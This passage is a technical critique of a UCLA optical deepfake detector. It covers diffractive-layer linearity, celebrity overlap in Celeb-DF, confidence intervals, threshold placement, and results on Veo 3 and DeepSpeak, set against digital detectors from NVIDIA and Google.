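The number of adjustable values explains why this is possible. A device with 100 input points and 100 output points has a matrix of 10,000 entries. One layer with 2,000 adjustable features can produce only a small part of the possible matrices, but five such layers have about as many adjustable values as the matrix has entries. Kulce et al. (2021), also from the UCLA group, showed that the range of possible transformations grows in proportion to the number of layers, up to a limit set by the sizes of the input and output areas.

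Both sides were right about the mathematics. The layers collapse into one matrix, and having more of them gives a better choice of matrix. The remaining dispute was largely over whether "deep" is a fair word for such a device. That dispute doesn't apply to the deepfake detector's optical bench at K=0, where there are no layers to collapse.

The critics had a second argument, though, and it applies to the bench with full force. They said that a linear, passive device would struggle to distinguish two very similar images if the difference between them was smaller than the noise. Passive optics add no energy, so the difference between two light fields cannot grow on the way to the sensor:

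‖U₁(z) − U₂(z)‖ ≤ ‖U₁(0) − U₂(0)‖.

The double bars mean the overall size of the difference, added up over the whole field. Mengu and colleagues replied that tiny changes to an image can also fool ordinary neural networks. That is true, but a digital network can at least amplify a small difference when it is useful.

This amplification has to happen in the encoder. Suppose a real face and its forged version gave phase patterns that differed by 0.1 radians at every pixel, higher at some and lower at others. The difference between the two light fields would carry only about 1% as much energy as either field, and it would still be about 1% at the camera. Software could amplify the small change in brightness afterwards, but it would also amplify the camera's noise. A trained encoder can give the two faces patterns that differ by π over half the tile, so that the difference carries 200 times as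 much energy. The optics can then direct that difference to the detectors.

### What phase and brightness add

The detector is nonlinear even without its encoder. The light field changes linearly between the SLM and the camera, but the SLM and camera themselves are nonlinear. The SLM turns a phase φ into a wave exp(iφ), so doubling φ does not double the wave, and the camera records the square of the wave's amplitude. Together, these two steps produce the cosines in the formula for the score.

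In the table of two patches, no weighted sum of the two phases can put both matching cases above a threshold and both non-matching cases below it, because the two pairs of sums have the same average whatever the weights. Phase encoding and brightness detection can separate the two kinds of case with two patches of light and one sensor.

Later work from the same laboratory uses the effect deliberately. *Breaking the Cascade* (2026) describes a single surface on which some of the phases depend on an input number and the rest stay fixed after training. The brightness at one sensor follows a chosen nonlinear function of the input, with no special material in the light's path. In its 2018 reply to critics, the laboratory had discussed crystals, polymers and other materials that respond differently to bright and dim light, none of which the deepfake setup uses.

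This rebuts the claim of perfect linearity as it applies to how a detector reading depends on the phases, but it doesn't make the optics equivalent to a deep digital network. The encoder can apply many nonlinear steps in a row, with trained weights between them, while the optical decoder follows one fixed sequence of setting the phases, letting the waves spread and recording the brightness. Diffractive layers between the SLM and the camera would allow a better choice of M but would not add a nonlinear step at each layer.

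### From printed layers to a digital front end

In the 2018 device, all the trained values were in the optics. Once the layers were made, recognising an image required only a source of waves and some detectors, with no digital network. The later work used the same method of training passive surfaces by simulating the waves that pass through them. Lin and colleagues also proposed using SLMs as adjustable layers, to correct for misalignment and to let one device learn several tasks.

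In a follow-up from the same year, the laboratory placed a diffractive optical network before an electronic one, which reduced the number of pixels the electronic network had to process. The deepfake detector uses the opposite order. Its paired sensors come from differential detection, which followed in 2019.

By 2023, the group had moved the digital network ahead of the optical layers. In *Learning diffractive optical communication around arbitrary opaque occlusions*, a neural network turns an image into a phase pattern, and diffractive layers rebuild the image from light that has passed around an obstacle. The group trained the network and the layers together. The deepfake detector is trained the same way, but its diffractive layers are optional.

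*Optical generative models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) described the laboratory's image generator, whose digital encoder started from random noise. For simple image sets such as digits and butterflies, the encoder was a few fully connected layers. The generator is the closest template for the deepfake detector, which takes video frames instead of noise and produces two brightness readings per video instead of a picture.

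Over eight years, much of the trained part of the system moved from the optics into the computer. At K=0, all of it is in the computer, the reverse of the 2018 arrangement. This makes the optical setup easier to build and retrain, because engineers can change the encoder without manufacturing anything, but it also means the light does less of the detection.

Trained layers can shift some of the work from the digital encoder back to the optics. *Snapshot 3D image projection using a diffractive decoder* compares trained layers with open space in a system that uses a digital encoder to project different pictures at different depths. In simulation, the correlation between the projected and intended pictures averaged 0.79 with open space, 0.92 with one trained layer and 0.93 with three. Open space did worst even though the group trained the encoder separately for each design. Forming four pictures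 at once is harder for the optics than making one of two areas brighter, as the deepfake detector does, which may be why open space does so well on Celeb-DF. Trained layers also helped the deepfake detector on harder face swaps, though only in simulation.

### The claim about "fundamental physical features"

After retraining on 50 Veo 3 videos, with less than 1% of a full training pass, the detector classified about 95% of the test videos correctly. Kashani and colleagues infer from this result that the optical decoder extracts "fundamental physical features".

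This is hard to accept as written. The Veo 3 experiment used the K=0 design, in which the light passes through open space, so the brief retraining could only have changed the encoder. Open space has no trainable parameters, so it can neither overfit nor learn a feature of real or generated video. Whatever carried over from face swaps to Veo 3 clips must have been in the encoder's weights.

Fast adaptation also has an ordinary explanation. A network that has learned to measure edges, skin texture and regular patterns can often handle a related task after small changes to its weights. Its Fourier branch, for instance, might respond to fine texture in both kinds of fake and need only to reweight the results. The network would then be detecting properties of the image files rather than of the light in the filmed scene.

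The optics could still have helped in a weaker sense, by shaping how the encoder was trained. The encoder trained through a simulation of the optics, so the evidence in its output patterns had to survive spreading and interference. That restriction might have made it less likely to rely on fragile quirks of one forgery program. The team could test this by giving the deep digital decoder the same 50 clips and the same amount of retraining. If the digital version also reached about 95%, the light would not explain the quick adaptation, but a clearly worse result would suggest that training through the optics helped.

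## What does the figure of 98% rest on?

The accuracy of 97.79% comes from a test on 210 Celeb-DF videos, half real and half fake. A single face-swapping method from 2019 produced all the fakes, and each one shows a celebrity who also appears in the training videos. The detector did very well within those limits, but the test can't establish its true accuracy to two decimal places.

### A face-swap collection from 2019

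*Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 590 real YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities and 5,639 fakes made by swapping the celebrities' faces. A typical clip lasts about 13 seconds at 30 frames a second, so the UCLA system's 12 frames are about 3% of it.

The swapping program is an autoencoder. It uses one encoder to compress the faces of all 59 celebrities and a separate decoder to rebuild each celebrity's face. To put actor A's face on actor B, the program compresses B's face into a code for its expression and pose, then uses A's decoder to rebuild a face from that code. It warps the new face to fit B's head, trims it and smooths the edges.

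Earlier collections used much the same method but looked worse. Their swapped faces were typically 64 or 128 pixels square, often with the wrong skin colour and a visible border. Li and colleagues raised the size to 256 pixels square and matched the new face's colour to the old one. They also drew a mask that covers the whole original face, and smoothed the positions of facial landmarks between frames to reduce flicker.

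These improvements made the fakes hard for the detectors of the time to identify. The team tested 13 detectors, none trained on Celeb-DF, and measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 13 detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.66 on Celeb-DF. One that had scored 0.997 on an older collection scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

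Celeb-DF's reputation as a hard test comes from results like these, but the UCLA team used an easier version of it. They trained their detector on Celeb-DF's own fakes, so the same program made the forgeries in training and in the test. That program leaves traces, such as the change in fine texture when it shrinks or rotates a 256-pixel face to fit a head. One of the 2019 detectors looked for this change. The UCLA encoder could have learned to do the same through its Fourier branch, although no published experiment shows which clues it uses.

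The 98% probably does not rest on flicker, the change in a face's average colour from one frame to the next. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, trained a detector to track flicker. It separated fakes made with a program called SimSwap from real videos perfectly, but scored only 0.604 on the original Celeb-DF fakes, whose makers had smoothed the flicker away. Most of the usable evidence in Celeb-DF therefore seems to lie within single frames, which suits an encoder that never compares frames.

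*Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of Celeb-DF's makers, calls the original dataset "insufficient to assess the generalizability" of detectors because it contains only one forgery method. The successor dataset contains 22 methods.

### The same celebrities in training and test

Celeb-DF comes with an official list of test videos, which contains 178 real videos and 340 fakes according to the survey *Deepfake Detection* (2022). Kashani and colleagues took 105 of each and kept them "entirely unseen during training", but people in these videos also appear in the training videos.

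Harraq checked the overlap between the official training and test lists. Every fake on the test list pairs two celebrities who are also paired in the training videos. The dataset's makers built 69% of the test fakes from real videos in the training set, and they used 90% of the real test videos to make training fakes.

Shared faces have misled researchers before. *DEEPFAKE CLI* (2022) describes a detector that reached 99% on another collection, the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, after a random split put the same faces in training and test. The developers concluded that it was learning the faces rather than the forgeries, so they grouped similar faces and kept each group on one side of the split. *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses* (2021) reports a model that had learned to detect Nicolas Cage instead of deepfakes. The problem can also arise without carelessness. In the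 experiments of *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2022), detectors learned to distinguish people without identity labels, which helped on images from the same collection but tended to mislead on others.

In Celeb-DF, recognising a celebrity is of little use by itself, because the same people appear in both real and fake videos. Recognising a pairing is more useful, because actor A's face with actor B's hair and lighting occurs only in fakes. A detector that has memorised the combination can flag a new A-on-B video without finding any trace of forgery. Overlap between training and test videos can also cause errors. If the training set contains B's genuine interview, labelled real, the detector may accept a fake made from it, and if the set contains only the fake, the detector may flag the genuine interview.

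Using Celeb-DF++ and CLIP, a general-purpose image network, Harraq found that overlap between training and test data can raise or lower the AUC. Removing training fakes that shared a pairing with test fakes lowered the AUC to 0.759, whereas removing the same number at random left it at 0.819, so the shared pairings had inflated the score. Removing real training videos that were used to make test fakes instead raised the AUC by 0.012.

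A comparison closer to the UCLA test gave a smaller change. When Harraq divided the videos at random, CLIP scored 0.976, and when the training and test videos also showed different people, it scored 0.957. The same paper reports an inflation of 0.30, but that was for a much weaker detector in a test that reused the test videos for training, which the UCLA team did not do. Shared celebrities are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 98%, but they could easily have changed it by a point or two, and it isn't certain whether they raised or lowered it. Splitting the existing videos again, with different celebrities in training and test, would answer the question without new videos or hardware.

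Going by the published percentages, 52 of the 59 celebrities are white, four are African American and three are Asian. Even a perfect score on Celeb-DF would be very little evidence of how often the detector mistakes real videos of African American or Asian people for fakes.

### 210 videos, 21,000 presentations

The 12 frames are drawn at random, and a different draw could change a verdict. The team therefore drew new frames from each of the 210 test videos 100 times, which produced 21,000 presentations. At 15 videos per pass, these made 1,400 different patterns on the SLM.

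| 15 videos per pass | Measured | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.79% | 98.12% |
| Sensitivity | 99.86% | 99.91% |
| Specificity | 95.72% | 96.31% |
| Missed fakes, out of 10,500 | about 15 | about 9 |
| False alarms, out of 10,500 | about 450 | about 390 |

The percentages come from the preprint, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

The simulation, which assumes perfect lenses and no camera noise, makes about 85% as many errors as the optical bench. Better optical parts would therefore remove only a small share of the errors. The rest come from the trained design itself, mainly because the encoder turns some real videos into patterns that resemble those of fakes.

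Accuracy varied somewhat between the 15 channels, from about 97% to 99%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.62 percentage points on the bench and 0.28 in simulation. Some variation is inevitable because each channel handled only 1,400 presentations. With an error rate of 2.21%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about

√(0.0221 × 0.9779 / 1400) = 0.0039,

or 0.39 percentage points. The simulated channels differ by no more than chance would predict, but the measured ones differ by clearly more. The bench really does treat some channels worse than others. This fits the team's explanation that lens distortion near the edge of the field lowered the accuracy of channels 4 and 15. The effect is small, and specificity accounts for most of it, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. Sensitivity stayed between about 99% and 100% in every channel.

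### How uncertain is the 97.79%?

The accuracy is less precise than it would be if it were based on 21,000 independent videos, because two presentations of one video are far from independent. They differ only in their 12 frames and share the celebrity, the camera, the lighting and, in a fake, the swapped face.

The detector may have flagged each of the 105 real videos four or five times in 100, or it may have flagged four videos every time, a fifth half the time, and the other 100 never. Both patterns give about 450 false alarms and the same specificity. In the second case, however, specificity depends heavily on which videos were in the test. Replacing one of the four videos the detector always flags with one it never flags would raise specificity by almost a percentage point.

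A standard formula converts repeated presentations into an equivalent number of independent videos:

n = 21,000 / (1 + 99ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between errors on two presentations of the same video. It is 0 if the first result doesn't help predict the second, and 1 if the two results always agree. The 99 is the number of other presentations of the same video.

The next step is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. Wilson's formula for the interval works well for percentages close to 100:

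(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured accuracy, 0.9779, and z is 1.96.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent videos | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,000 | 97.6–98.0% |
| 0.1 | about 1,930 | 97.0–98.4% |
| 0.5 | about 416 | 95.9–98.8% |
| 1 | 210 | 94.8–99.1% |

Calculating ρ would require a count of errors for each video, which the preprint's averages don't provide. ρ seems likely to be high because the face swap runs through the whole clip, so a video with faint traces in one set of frames probably has faint traces in the next. The cautious choice is the bottom row, which treats each video as a single unit and gives an accuracy of roughly 95% to 99%.

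Specificity is even less certain because it is based on only the 105 real videos. The same calculation gives a range of about 90% to 98%, which corresponds to wrongly flagging between one in ten and one in 50 real videos. The interval for sensitivity is about 96% to 100%, so the figure of 99.86% is compatible with a detector that misses one fake in 30.

Videos of the same celebrity may also resemble each other, which could widen the intervals further but doesn't have to. When Harraq calculated intervals for one very accurate detector, resampling by video gave 0.997 to 1.000 and resampling by person gave 0.996 to 1.000, although that test included only nine people.

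Repeating the test 100 times was still useful because it averaged out the effect of which frames were randomly drawn and gave the optics 1,400 different patterns to process. The optical hardware's accuracy came within 0.33 percentage points of the simulation's on the same test videos, which is good evidence that the hardware does what the computer model predicts. For estimating how the detector would do on a new celebrity interview, the relevant sample size is the 210 test videos. The deep digital decoder's lead of 0.45 points is far too small to establish which decoder is more accurate.

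All these intervals apply only to new videos that resemble Celeb-DF's. Specificity can fall sharply on other videos. For example, Harraq's colour-tracking detectors, trained on Celeb-DF++, flagged at least 99% of the real videos in a different collection as fake.

### Where to draw the line between real and fake

Accuracy depends on how well the scores separate real videos from fake ones and on where the engineers set the threshold. The UCLA system uses a threshold of zero, where the two detectors receive equal amounts of light. Kashani and colleagues also report a statistic that measures the separation independently of the threshold.

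This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D. For any score t, let R(t) be the share of real videos that score t or less, and let F(t) be the same share for fakes. D is the largest gap between them:

D = max |R(t) − F(t)|.

If every real video scores lower than every fake, some t lies above all the real scores and below all the fake ones. At that t, R(t) = 1 and F(t) = 0, so D = 1. If real and fake videos have the same distribution of scores, D = 0.

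D also sets the highest accuracy that any threshold can reach. If the system calls a video fake whenever its score exceeds t, specificity is R(t) and sensitivity is 1 − F(t). With equal numbers of real and fake videos, accuracy is the average of the two:

accuracy = ½[R(t) + 1 − F(t)] = ½[1 + R(t) − F(t)] ≤ (1 + D)/2.

The best threshold is the one where the gap is widest, and there the accuracy equals (1 + D)/2.

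In the bench tests, D averaged 0.9733 across the 15 channels, so the best possible accuracy, with an ideal threshold for each channel, was 98.67%. The measured accuracy, with a threshold of zero, was 0.88 percentage points lower. In a batch of 1,000 videos, half real and half fake, the system would make about 13 errors with the ideal thresholds and about 22 with a threshold of zero.

The system flags many real videos and misses almost no fakes, so its threshold of zero is too low. Suppose the highest-scoring real videos reach +0.05 and nearly all the fakes score above +0.10. Raising the threshold to +0.07 would clear the real videos and still catch nearly all the fakes.

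Celeb-DF has 9.6 fakes for every real video, and this imbalance could have caused the shift. If the team trained on that mix without correcting for it, the detector with the lowest training loss would start from odds of 9.6 to 1 that a clip is fake. A clip whose frames fit a real video three times better than a fake one would then still be classified as fake, at odds of about three to one. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake videos, that starting assumption produces false alarms.

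The best possible accuracies are slightly optimistic, because finding the widest gap means choosing each threshold after seeing the test results. Engineers would have to set the thresholds on separate videos, and accuracy on new videos would probably be a little lower.

### Why 18 videos scored lower than 15

The difference between separation and threshold matters most for the denser design.

| | 15 videos, 12 frames each | 18 videos, 16 frames each |
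|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, simulated | 98.12% | 96.46% |
| Accuracy, measured | 97.79% | 96.13% |
| Average D, measured | 0.9733 | 0.9810 |
| Best possible accuracy, calculated | 98.67% | 99.05% |
| Loss from the threshold, calculated | 0.88 points | 2.92 points |

Going from 15 videos to 18 lowered the measured accuracy by 1.66 points. Optics and Photonics News reports the same drop for the journal version. Nearly all the extra errors are false alarms. Sensitivity was about 100%, so an accuracy of 96.13% implies a specificity of about 92%, or one false alarm for every 13 real videos.

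The team blame cross-talk, but if stray light disturbed the scores at random, it would make real and fake videos harder to tell apart and lower D. D rose slightly instead, by an amount equivalent to less than one video in a test of 210. That is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that the scores became harder to separate. With ideal thresholds, the 18-video design would have done at least as well as the other one.

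A misplaced threshold therefore explains much of the loss. Cross-talk may still have contributed by shifting the ideal threshold, for instance if stray light tends to brighten the positive detectors more than the negative ones. That would be much easier to repair than lost information, because the engineers could measure the shift on a set of known videos and subtract it from later scores without changing the optics.

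Accuracy fell by 1.66 points in simulation too, so the average drop must come from the trained design or from effects the simulation already includes, not from faults in the real hardware. Those faults do show up as differences between channels. The standard deviation across channels was 1.33 points in the hardware tests and only 0.52 in simulation, which supports the idea that tighter packing makes the system more sensitive to imperfect lenses and alignment.

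The 18-video design also used 16 frames per video instead of 12, so each verdict drew on a third more footage. The extra frames may have improved the separation and hidden some damage from cross-talk. A trial with 18 videos and 12 frames each would isolate the effect of packing. After a little retraining on Veo 3 clips, the 18-video design did no worse than the 15-video one. This is another hint about the effect of packing, because retraining can recentre the scores but cannot move the videos further apart on the display.

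### Other detectors at about 98%

Scores near 98% are normal for digital detectors trained on Celeb-DF. The UCLA team's own deep digital decoder reached 98.24%, and the digital detector DYMAPIA scored above 99%. The optical system's achievement is to match or nearly match these scores, not beat them, while using light to produce 15 verdicts at once.

A lower score can be more impressive if the test is harder. The facial-movement detector that 刘 describes had an average accuracy above 95% on several established collections. That is below 97.79%, but the detector learned from more than 450 hours of real video and no fakes. It predicts how a speaking face should move and flags videos that depart too far from the prediction.

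Researchers have been announcing detectors with near-perfect accuracy for years. In April 2024, a team at Drexel University posted a paper on MISLnet, a program that looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels. Live Science's *New AI algorithm flags deepfakes with 98% accuracy* reported that MISLnet correctly identified 98.3% of wholly AI-generated videos and that rival systems scored at least 93%. In the headline, Live Science called it better than any other available tool. In September 2026, a month before the press coverage of the UCLA system, *Optical Scanning Holography Detects AI-Generated Satellite Images With 99.31% Accuracy* (Jain, 2026) reported on a detector that combines spatial, frequency and phase information.

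These percentages can't be used to rank the detectors because they come from different tests. MISLnet's 98.3% is for clips with no original footage, the holography figure is for satellite pictures, and the UCLA figure is for celebrity face swaps made with a 2019 program. A fair ranking would require training all the detectors on the same examples and testing them on the same videos.

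## Does it work on newer and harder fakes?

The 98% applies to face swaps from a 2019 program. Kashani and colleagues also tried their design on clips from Google's Veo 3 and on DeepSpeak, a collection of newer and more convincing fakes. On Veo 3 clips, the optical bench was 94.80% accurate after the team retrained the encoder on 50 examples. On DeepSpeak, the preprint gives only simulated results, about 77% with open space and about 88% with two diffractive layers. The encoder apparently learned from the same kind of fake in every test, so none of these figures measures how well the system would do on a generator it had never seen.

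### The Veo 3 test

Kashani and colleagues gave real videos from Celeb-DF to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, with a structured prompt asking for a detailed description of each video's face, pose, lighting, scene and movement. Veo 3 then generated a new clip from each description. The descriptions didn't name anyone, so an interview with a famous actor might become "a man in his forties with short dark hair talks and nods under warm studio light", and Veo 3 would produce a stranger who fits those words.

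The generated and real clips show similar people in similar settings. Matching them this way was sensible, because otherwise the detector could have scored well by recognising the subject, for example if the generated clips had shown astronauts and the real ones chat-show guests.

The retraining took less than 1% of a full training pass. Celeb-DF has more than 5,500 videos outside its official test list, so showing the encoder 50 clips once would fit that figure. The team then tested the system on 105 real and 105 generated videos it had not trained on, again with 100 random draws of frames and 15 videos per pass.

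| 15 videos per pass, measured | Celeb-DF face swaps | Veo 3 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.79% | 94.80% |
| Sensitivity | 99.86% | 97.61% |
| Specificity | 95.72% | 92.00% |
| Missed fakes, out of 10,500 (calculated) | about 15 | about 250 |
| False alarms, out of 10,500 (calculated) | about 450 | 840 |
| Average D | 0.9733 | 0.9087 |
| Best possible accuracy (calculated) | 98.67% | 95.44% |

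Accuracy dropped by three percentage points, but the rate of missed fakes rose roughly 17-fold, from about one in 700 face swaps to one in 42 Veo 3 clips. That matters because the design's main selling point is that almost no fake gets past it.

False alarms also nearly doubled. That is odd if the real half of the test came from Celeb-DF, as the team's account of the dataset suggests, because those videos would be the same sort of celebrity interviews as before. The most likely cause is the retraining. If the 50 clips were all fakes, each adjustment would have pushed scores towards "fake", and some real videos would have been labelled as fake.

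Accuracy fell mainly because the scores of real and generated videos overlap more than those of real and face-swapped ones. An ideal threshold for each channel would have raised the bench's accuracy by only 0.64 points, to 95.44%. The optics also explain little of the loss. Simulated accuracy was 95.32%, and simulated sensitivity works out at 97.62%, practically the same as on the bench. The hardware's extra errors were all false alarms. Channel 12, near the bottom edge of the display, deviated most from the simulation.

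The 18-video design scored 95.16% on the bench, 0.36 points more than the 15-video design, a difference of less than one video in a test of 210. Its average D was also higher, at 0.9437, which corresponds to a best possible accuracy of 97.2%. It uses four more frames per video, which may help when each frame contains only faint evidence.

Counting each of the 210 videos as one unit, as for Celeb-DF, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97% for the 94.80% accuracy. This overlaps the interval for Celeb-DF, but the detector missed 250 fakes here, compared with 15 on Celeb-DF, which makes it hard to believe the two tests were equally easy.

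### What else differs between the real and generated clips

The fakes in Celeb-DF are altered copies of real videos, so the real and fake versions share a camera, a room and most of their file history. The Veo 3 test lacks that safeguard. Cameras recorded the real videos, YouTube compressed them and the makers of Celeb-DF processed them in 2019, while the generated clips came straight from Google. A detector could tell the two groups apart by their file histories without learning anything about AI generation.

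Cropping the frames to the face removes some of these accidental clues, including the shape of the picture, captions, channel logos, visible corner labels and most of the background. Drawing 12 random frames hides the length of the clip. The system also ignores sound, which can contain other shortcuts. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), a paper on detectors that use both sound and pictures, includes a check for silence at the start of DeepSpeak's clips. The silence was mostly balanced between real and fake clips, but two lip-sync programs accounted for an unusual share of the clips with the shortest silences. A detector that used sound could have exploited this.

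Cropping can't remove a difference that runs through the face itself. Suppose the software resizes every face to 256 pixels across, doubling a real face that was 128 pixels wide in an old interview and halving a generated one that was 512 pixels wide. If compression left a faint grid every eight pixels in both originals, the grid now repeats every 16 pixels in the real face and every four in the generated one. The encoder's Fourier branch would detect 16 stripes across the first crop and 64 across the second. The enlarged face would also contain almost no detail finer than 64 stripes across, because 128 pixels cannot show more. These sizes are invented, but any consistent difference in size or compression would leave a similar mark.

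The encoder might also have learned to respond to Google's watermark. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) describes SynthID, an invisible pattern that Google's generators add to their output and that should survive ordinary editing. If the Veo 3 clips carried this pattern, it could have survived cropping too. I would not put much weight on this, since 50 clips are a small sample for learning a pattern designed to be imperceptible.

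The real and fake videos also show different people. The real videos show celebrities whose faces the encoder had already seen many times in training, while the Veo 3 videos show invented people. During retraining, the encoder could have learned to treat unfamiliar faces as fake. Cropping to the face would not prevent this, because the faces themselves differ.

Two fairly simple controls would show how much these differences matter. The team could resize and compress both groups of videos identically before cropping, and they could add real videos of unknown people from another source. If specificity fell sharply on the new videos, that would mean the detector had learned to recognize Celeb-DF rather than real videos in general. Harraq's colour-tracking detectors failed this way when they flagged nearly all the real videos in an unfamiliar collection as fake.

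The preprint's main text doesn't report accuracy on Veo 3 clips before retraining. That figure would show whether anything learned from face swaps carries over to generated video. Without it, the test is still useful, but it only measures how quickly the system adapts to a known generator. Kashani and colleagues claim "strong generalization" across increasingly difficult fakes, which is broader than the Veo 3 test can support.

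### DeepSpeak and its lookalike faces

DeepSpeak contains webcam recordings of people talking and gesturing, and fakes of those people. Its first version has 21.2 hours of real video showing 219 people and 26.8 hours of fakes, according to *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025). Researchers made these fakes for research, although the UCLA team call the collection "real-world deepfake recordings". None of the team's three test sets consists of deepfakes that somebody had circulated.

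The face swaps are hard to detect because DeepSpeak's makers paired people who already looked alike. They used CLIP, the general-purpose image network, to turn each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. A usual measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are is

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Swapping two similar faces leaves less to correct. The skin colours nearly match, the new face fits the head, and the program needs less warping and blending, so it leaves fainter traces. Kashani and colleagues add that the pairing also took voices into account.

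DeepSpeak includes lip-syncs and avatars as well as face swaps. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the programs behind each version. In version 1.1, two lip-sync programs, Wav2Lip and VideoRetalking, made more than half of the fakes. A face swap replaces everything from chin to eyebrows, but a lip-sync changes only the mouth to match new speech. If the mouth takes up a third of a face crop's width and a quarter of its height, about 92% of the crop is still genuine. Version 2.0 adds avatars, which are whole videos made from one still picture.

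Kashani and colleagues describe DeepSpeak as a face-swap dataset, but in the main text they don't specify which version they used or whether they left out the lip-syncs. If the test contained only lookalike face swaps, the 77% score would mean that the encoder struggles with the kind of fake it was designed for. The low score would be less surprising if lip-syncs made up half the test.

It also matters whether the same people appear in both the training and test sets. In the paper on biometric anomalies, the researchers put 116 people in the training set and 25 in each of two other sets, with nobody in more than one. If the UCLA team divided DeepSpeak similarly, some of the fall from 98% to 77% may come from unfamiliar people rather than better forgeries, and 77% would then be the more realistic figure.

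### What the diffractive layers improve

Trained diffractive layers give the designers some control over how the light combines, which could help with fainter evidence of a fake. In simulation, accuracy rose as Kashani and colleagues added layers, but they have not reported a bench test with layers.

They also give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D for each design, so readers can calculate how much of the improvement comes from better separation of real and fake videos.

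| Diffractive layers (K) | Accuracy, simulated | D, simulated | Best possible accuracy, calculated | Loss from the threshold, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 77% | 0.737 | 86.9% | about 10 points |
| 1 | about 87% | 0.761 | 88.1% | about 1 point |
| 2 | about 88% | 0.793 | 89.7% | about 2 points |

With an ideal threshold, accuracy would rise only from 86.9% to 89.7%, so better separation accounts for less than three of the 11 points gained. The other eight come from a better-placed threshold. The first layer added about ten points to the accuracy but only 1.2 to the accuracy with an ideal threshold.

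The changes in the two error rates fit this reading. Specificity was about 24 points higher with the two-layer design (K=2) than with the open-space design (K=0), and sensitivity was about two points lower. For example, if the open-space design caught 95% of fakes and cleared 59% of real videos, the two-layer design would catch 93% and clear 83%. Raising the threshold for calling a video fake also tends to increase specificity and reduce sensitivity.

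Engineers can move a threshold without a diffractive layer. Recalibrating the open-space system on known videos should recover most of the missing ten points, though probably not all of them.

The added layers may still be worth having. D rose with each one, and a gain of 2.8 points would remove about a fifth of the errors that remain at the ideal threshold. But the gain is small and comes from only three simulated designs. In a test of 210 videos, it would amount to about six videos, and two training runs of the same design can differ by that much. The team state that they kept the digital encoder unchanged as they added layers, but if they kept only its structure and retrained its weights each time, some of the gain could come from the encoder.

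### Higher figures in the journal version

The journal version's figures are higher than the preprint's, by 12 points for the original system (89.0%) and by nearly eight points with two diffractive layers (95.8%). Optics and Photonics News, which reports them, doesn't name the dataset or specify whether the results are simulated, but the comparison appears to be the DeepSpeak one.

Correcting the threshold alone could not have raised the preprint's designs to the journal's accuracy figures on the same balanced test. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, an accuracy of A requires a D of at least 2A − 1. The journal's accuracies of 89.0% and 95.8% therefore require D values of at least 0.78 and 0.916, but the preprint's values were 0.737 and 0.793.

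So the team must have changed the trained system, the test videos or both. They may have trained for longer, used more frames, chosen a different part of DeepSpeak or moved to another dataset. It isn't clear from the preprint or the magazine's account which of these they did. If the test stayed the same, the system has improved and the preprint's 77% is out of date, but if the test became easier, the higher numbers mean much less.

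The gain from the layers shrinks from about 11 points to 6.8, but the share of errors that the layers remove grows from roughly half to more than 60%. Whether the threshold still explains most of the gain depends on the new values of D.

The magazine also reports that the two-layer system beat the best digital detector while using about a tenth of the energy. "Best" presumably means the best of those the team tested, which the article doesn't name. In the preprint's comparison on Celeb-DF, the deep digital decoder did slightly better than the open-space optics. The 94.80% accuracy on Veo 3 comes from the preprint, as the magazine gives no figure for it.

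### A digital detector for general use

NVIDIA released a detector for newsrooms, media companies and individual users on 21 July 2026. It is a useful comparison because NVIDIA designed it for video in general rather than for one collection of videos. According to DoNews' *英伟达推出合成视频检测器NIM，准确率最高达92%* (2026), it correctly classified 92% of uncompressed videos, 85% at a compression level of 15% and 82% at a level of 50%.

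According to DoNews' *英伟达推出AI视频检测服务，准确率最高达92%* (2026), the program reduces a video to frames of 504 by 504 pixels and passes them to DINOv2 or DINOv3, general-purpose image networks from Meta. It scores each frame between 0 and 1, then averages those scores to rate the whole video. Averaging can hide a short forgery. If the frames in one second of a ten-second clip score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the average is only 0.14.

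Both news items carry a notice that an AI model wrote them, so their numbers need checking against NVIDIA's documentation. They also omit which generators and how many videos were in the test. The reported 92% is lower than the UCLA system's 94.80%, but the UCLA team had just retrained their encoder on the one generator in their test, an advantage that a detector for general use doesn't have.

The effect of compression may be more informative than the headline figure. NVIDIA's error rate rises from 8% on uncompressed videos to 18% on the most compressed ones. Nearly every video on a social network has been compressed at least once, so the 92% figure is a best case.

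NVIDIA's detector examines frames without first looking for a face, so unlike the UCLA system, it can also score a generated clip of an explosion or an empty street. The UCLA team made their Veo 3 clips from descriptions of celebrity interviews, so the 94.80% applies only to that sort of scene.

Forgery programs change quickly, so any test set becomes outdated. *BabelFake*, a multilingual collection from October 2026, contains face swaps, lip-syncs and animated portraits. Only three of its methods date from before 2025. Its face swaps come from four programs, including CanonSwap and DeepLiveCam, both from 2025. Running the UCLA detector on these swaps without retraining would be a much harder test than Celeb-DF.

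For some generators, a platform may be able to check for a watermark instead of judging the picture. Voss reports that Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026 and that it recognises watermarked output from Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA models. It can't identify clips from generators that don't add such a watermark, including most open-source ones. Platforms still need trained detectors for those clips, but a detector's developers are least likely to have had examples of them.

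### Why detectors fail on new generators

During training, a detector learns to rely most on the traces that best identify the fakes in its training data, and it need not learn every other difference between real and fake video. If a new generator doesn't leave those traces, the detector can miss its videos even when they contain other evidence of being fake.

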